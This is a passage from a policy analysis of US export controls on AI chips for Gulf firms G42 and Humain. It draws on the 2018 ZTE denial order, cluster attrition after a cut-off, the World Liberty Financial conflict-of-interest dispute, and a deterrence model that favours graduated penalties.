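The most complete example of an American supply penalty is the case of ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company whose largest shareholder was mostly state-owned. In March 2016 BIS put ZTE on the Entity List for illegally supplying American technology to Iran, but within weeks it gave the company temporary permission to keep buying. ZTE settled in March 2017 and paid $892 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *ZTE Back in Business as Commerce Department Lifts Denial Order* (2018). BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order, which would have barred others from supplying ZTE with goods covered by the EAR, but suspended it as long as ZTE complied with the settlement.

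ZTE broke the settlement. The Commerce Department found that the company had paid full bonuses to employees involved in the Iranian sales, failed to reprimand them and lied about it (Fortune, 2018). BIS activated the ban on 15 April 2018. ZTE could not build its products without parts from American companies such as Qualcomm and Intel, and within a month it had stopped its main operations. *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the ban also covered updates and patches for ZTE equipment already in use.

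On 13 May President Trump said on Twitter that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote, and said he had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved a new settlement with ZTE on 8 June. ZTE had to pay another $1 billion and place $400 million in escrow at an American bank, and the United States could take any future penalty from that money. The company also had to replace its entire board and senior leadership and accept compliance officials chosen by BIS, according to Thompson Hine (2018).

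In early July 2018, ZTE received temporary permission to resume some business while American lawmakers were still pushing for heavier sanctions (Meyer, 2018). The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 13 July, after ZTE deposited the escrow money (Commerce Department, 2018). ZTE was then placed on a ten-year probation, during which BIS can reactivate the ban at once. The company expected a heavy loss for the first half of the year (RCR Wireless, 2018).

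The ban was meant to last seven years but lasted 89 days. It still let Washington collect a second large penalty and remove the leaders of a partly state-owned company in another country. The case shows that a cut-off can force a firm to accept harsh terms, but also that a president may not keep it in place once he sees its effects.

BIS would find it harder to treat G42 the way it treated ZTE. ZTE's payments and escrow deposit came to about $2.3 billion, which is about 0.2 per cent of the $1 trillion held by the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, another institution Tahnoon chairs. If BIS demanded a new board, it would be asking the UAE to remove Tahnoon, its national security adviser, from G42, or Saudi Arabia to remove its crown prince from Humain.

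### What a cut-off leaves running

ZTE needed new American parts for every phone it built, whereas a data centre can keep using the chips it already has. After a cut-off, the operator would get no new processors, spare parts or help from the manufacturer. This would stop the data centre from expanding, but its installed machines could run their existing software long afterwards. If Nvidia is right that its chips contain no back doors, the US government could not switch them off remotely.

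The cluster would shrink as processors failed. If a fraction f fails each year and the operator can't replace them, the number left after t years is

n(t) = n(0) × (1 − f)^t

Assuming that 10 per cent of working processors fail each year, about 20,700 of the 35,000 would still work after five years. At the speed and efficiency used earlier, they could perform 10^26 operations in 56 days, compared with 33 days for all 35,000. The decline could be faster if cooling or networking equipment also broke down, or slower if technicians took parts from dead machines. G42 would lose much more by missing the next generations of chips. Five years after a cut-off, it could still train a model above California's threshold, but its competitors would probably have far larger clusters by then.

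Washington has more control where an American company runs the machines. It could order Microsoft in Abu Dhabi, or AWS in its planned Saudi cloud zone, to stop serving a customer, and the customer would lose access immediately. Humain will operate its own Nvidia systems, so the same order would not cut off access to them.

Chinese suppliers could replace part of what was lost. By the figures given earlier, one processor in a GB300 system does about as much 16-bit arithmetic as three of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, so matching 35,000 of those processors would take more than 110,000 Ascends. Huawei would also have to supply China's own laboratories. DeepSeek's reported trouble with training on Ascend chips suggests that a Gulf company could move its chatbots to Huawei hardware sooner than its largest training runs. Core42 would have an advantage because it already builds software that works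 across different makes of chip.

A complete cut-off would also remove G42's main reason for avoiding Huawei. Saudi Arabia might turn to China even sooner, since it never cut its ties to Chinese hardware makers as thoroughly as G42 did. The threat of a cut-off now has little effect on Chinese laboratories, as Zhipu's listing showed.

### War, investment and World Liberty Financial

Officials who wanted to punish G42 would have to persuade colleagues who need something else from the UAE. American forces use an air base near Abu Dhabi, and the UAE has promised large investments in the United States. The July 2026 rule credits the country's help in the war against Iran. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that helping against Iran doesn't show that the UAE can keep a data centre secure, according to The Jerusalem Post.

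A dispute about the president's family makes any decision on G42 harder still. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for about $500 million. Senate Banking Democrats cite press reports that Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front, and that at least $31 million went to the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy.

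In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, in this case one dollar. Its issuer holds the money that buyers pay and can earn interest on it. According to a Bloomberg estimate quoted by the Democrats, a 4 per cent yield on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million.

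The Democrats list ten decisions from 2025 and early 2026 that they say benefited the UAE, including the approval of G42's first 35,000 chips. They argue that these decisions raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. In July, Senator Warren called the new export rule "corrupt" and asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick and BIS head Kessler to testify about it.

The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who had praised G42's monitoring plan, told Congress that the United States wants to export AI chips, so the accusation is wrong to assume that the UAE got technology it could not otherwise have had. TNW points out that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct against any party. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that the rule contains no evidence that the UAE's dealings with World Liberty influenced it.

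The order of events does not prove that one caused another. Tahnoon had been asking for chips since the Biden administration, and the cancellation of the AI Diffusion Rule, which is on the Democrats' list, affected many other countries. Humain received the same chip allowance as G42 on the same day, which the World Liberty purchase doesn't explain. The Federal Register notice doesn't mention improper influence, but that is weak evidence that there was none, because nobody would expect such a notice to record it.

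Even if the investments influenced nothing, they will affect how people see future enforcement. If BIS forgave a small breach by G42 for good technical reasons, critics would suspect a favour to a business partner of the president's family. An independent audit of G42's compliance would help BIS defend either a lenient or a harsh decision.

### Who needs whom

Supporters of chip sales to the Gulf argue that the sales give Washington lasting influence. A country that builds its AI industry on American chips needs new ones every few years, along with software and repairs. G42's concessions, from removing Huawei's equipment to considering American owners, support this argument, since a company that had never bought American chips would have had no reason to offer them. TNW observes that each concession secured permission with an end date, and that even the UAE's investment pledge has not secured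 permanent access.

The opposing argument is that Washington also comes to depend on the buyer. Microsoft and OpenAI have large projects in the UAE, and MGX has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the United States cut off Abu Dhabi, American companies could be among the loudest to complain. The UAE could also slow its investments or become less helpful in the next war, and the United States can't take back chips that are already running.

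Washington's leverage will probably weaken as the campus grows. G42's first deliveries cover only a small part of it, so Washington can still withhold nearly everything Abu Dhabi wants. Once most of the campus is running, a cut-off would threaten upgrades and repairs, and it would harm American tenants much more than it would today.

Politics also changes the deterrence comparison. A firm has to consider whether Washington would really impose a penalty and keep it in place. If q is the chance of that, the firm complies when

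p × q × L > B

where p is still the chance of discovery, L the loss and B the gain from breaking the rule. Take a breach with an even chance of discovery. A cut-off that would cost G42 $10 billion, but that it thinks Washington has only a 10 per cent chance of carrying through, amounts to an expected loss of $0.5 billion. A delayed shipment that would cost $2 billion and has an 80 per cent chance of happening amounts to $0.8 billion. The figures are invented, but ZTE and Halkbank both suggest that q can be low for the harshest penalties against state-linked firms.

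BIS could therefore deter G42 better with smaller penalties announced in advance. If it renews the company's approval in April 2027, it could release chips in batches and hold back the next batch whenever G42 files a report late or turns away an inspector. Abu Dhabi could accept a delay of a few months without a public quarrel, and American officials wouldn't have to choose between imposing the penalty and keeping an air base. Humain's licences could work the same way. Washington could not use this method on DeepSeek unless it first allowed sales of chips that the company wanted to keep receiving.
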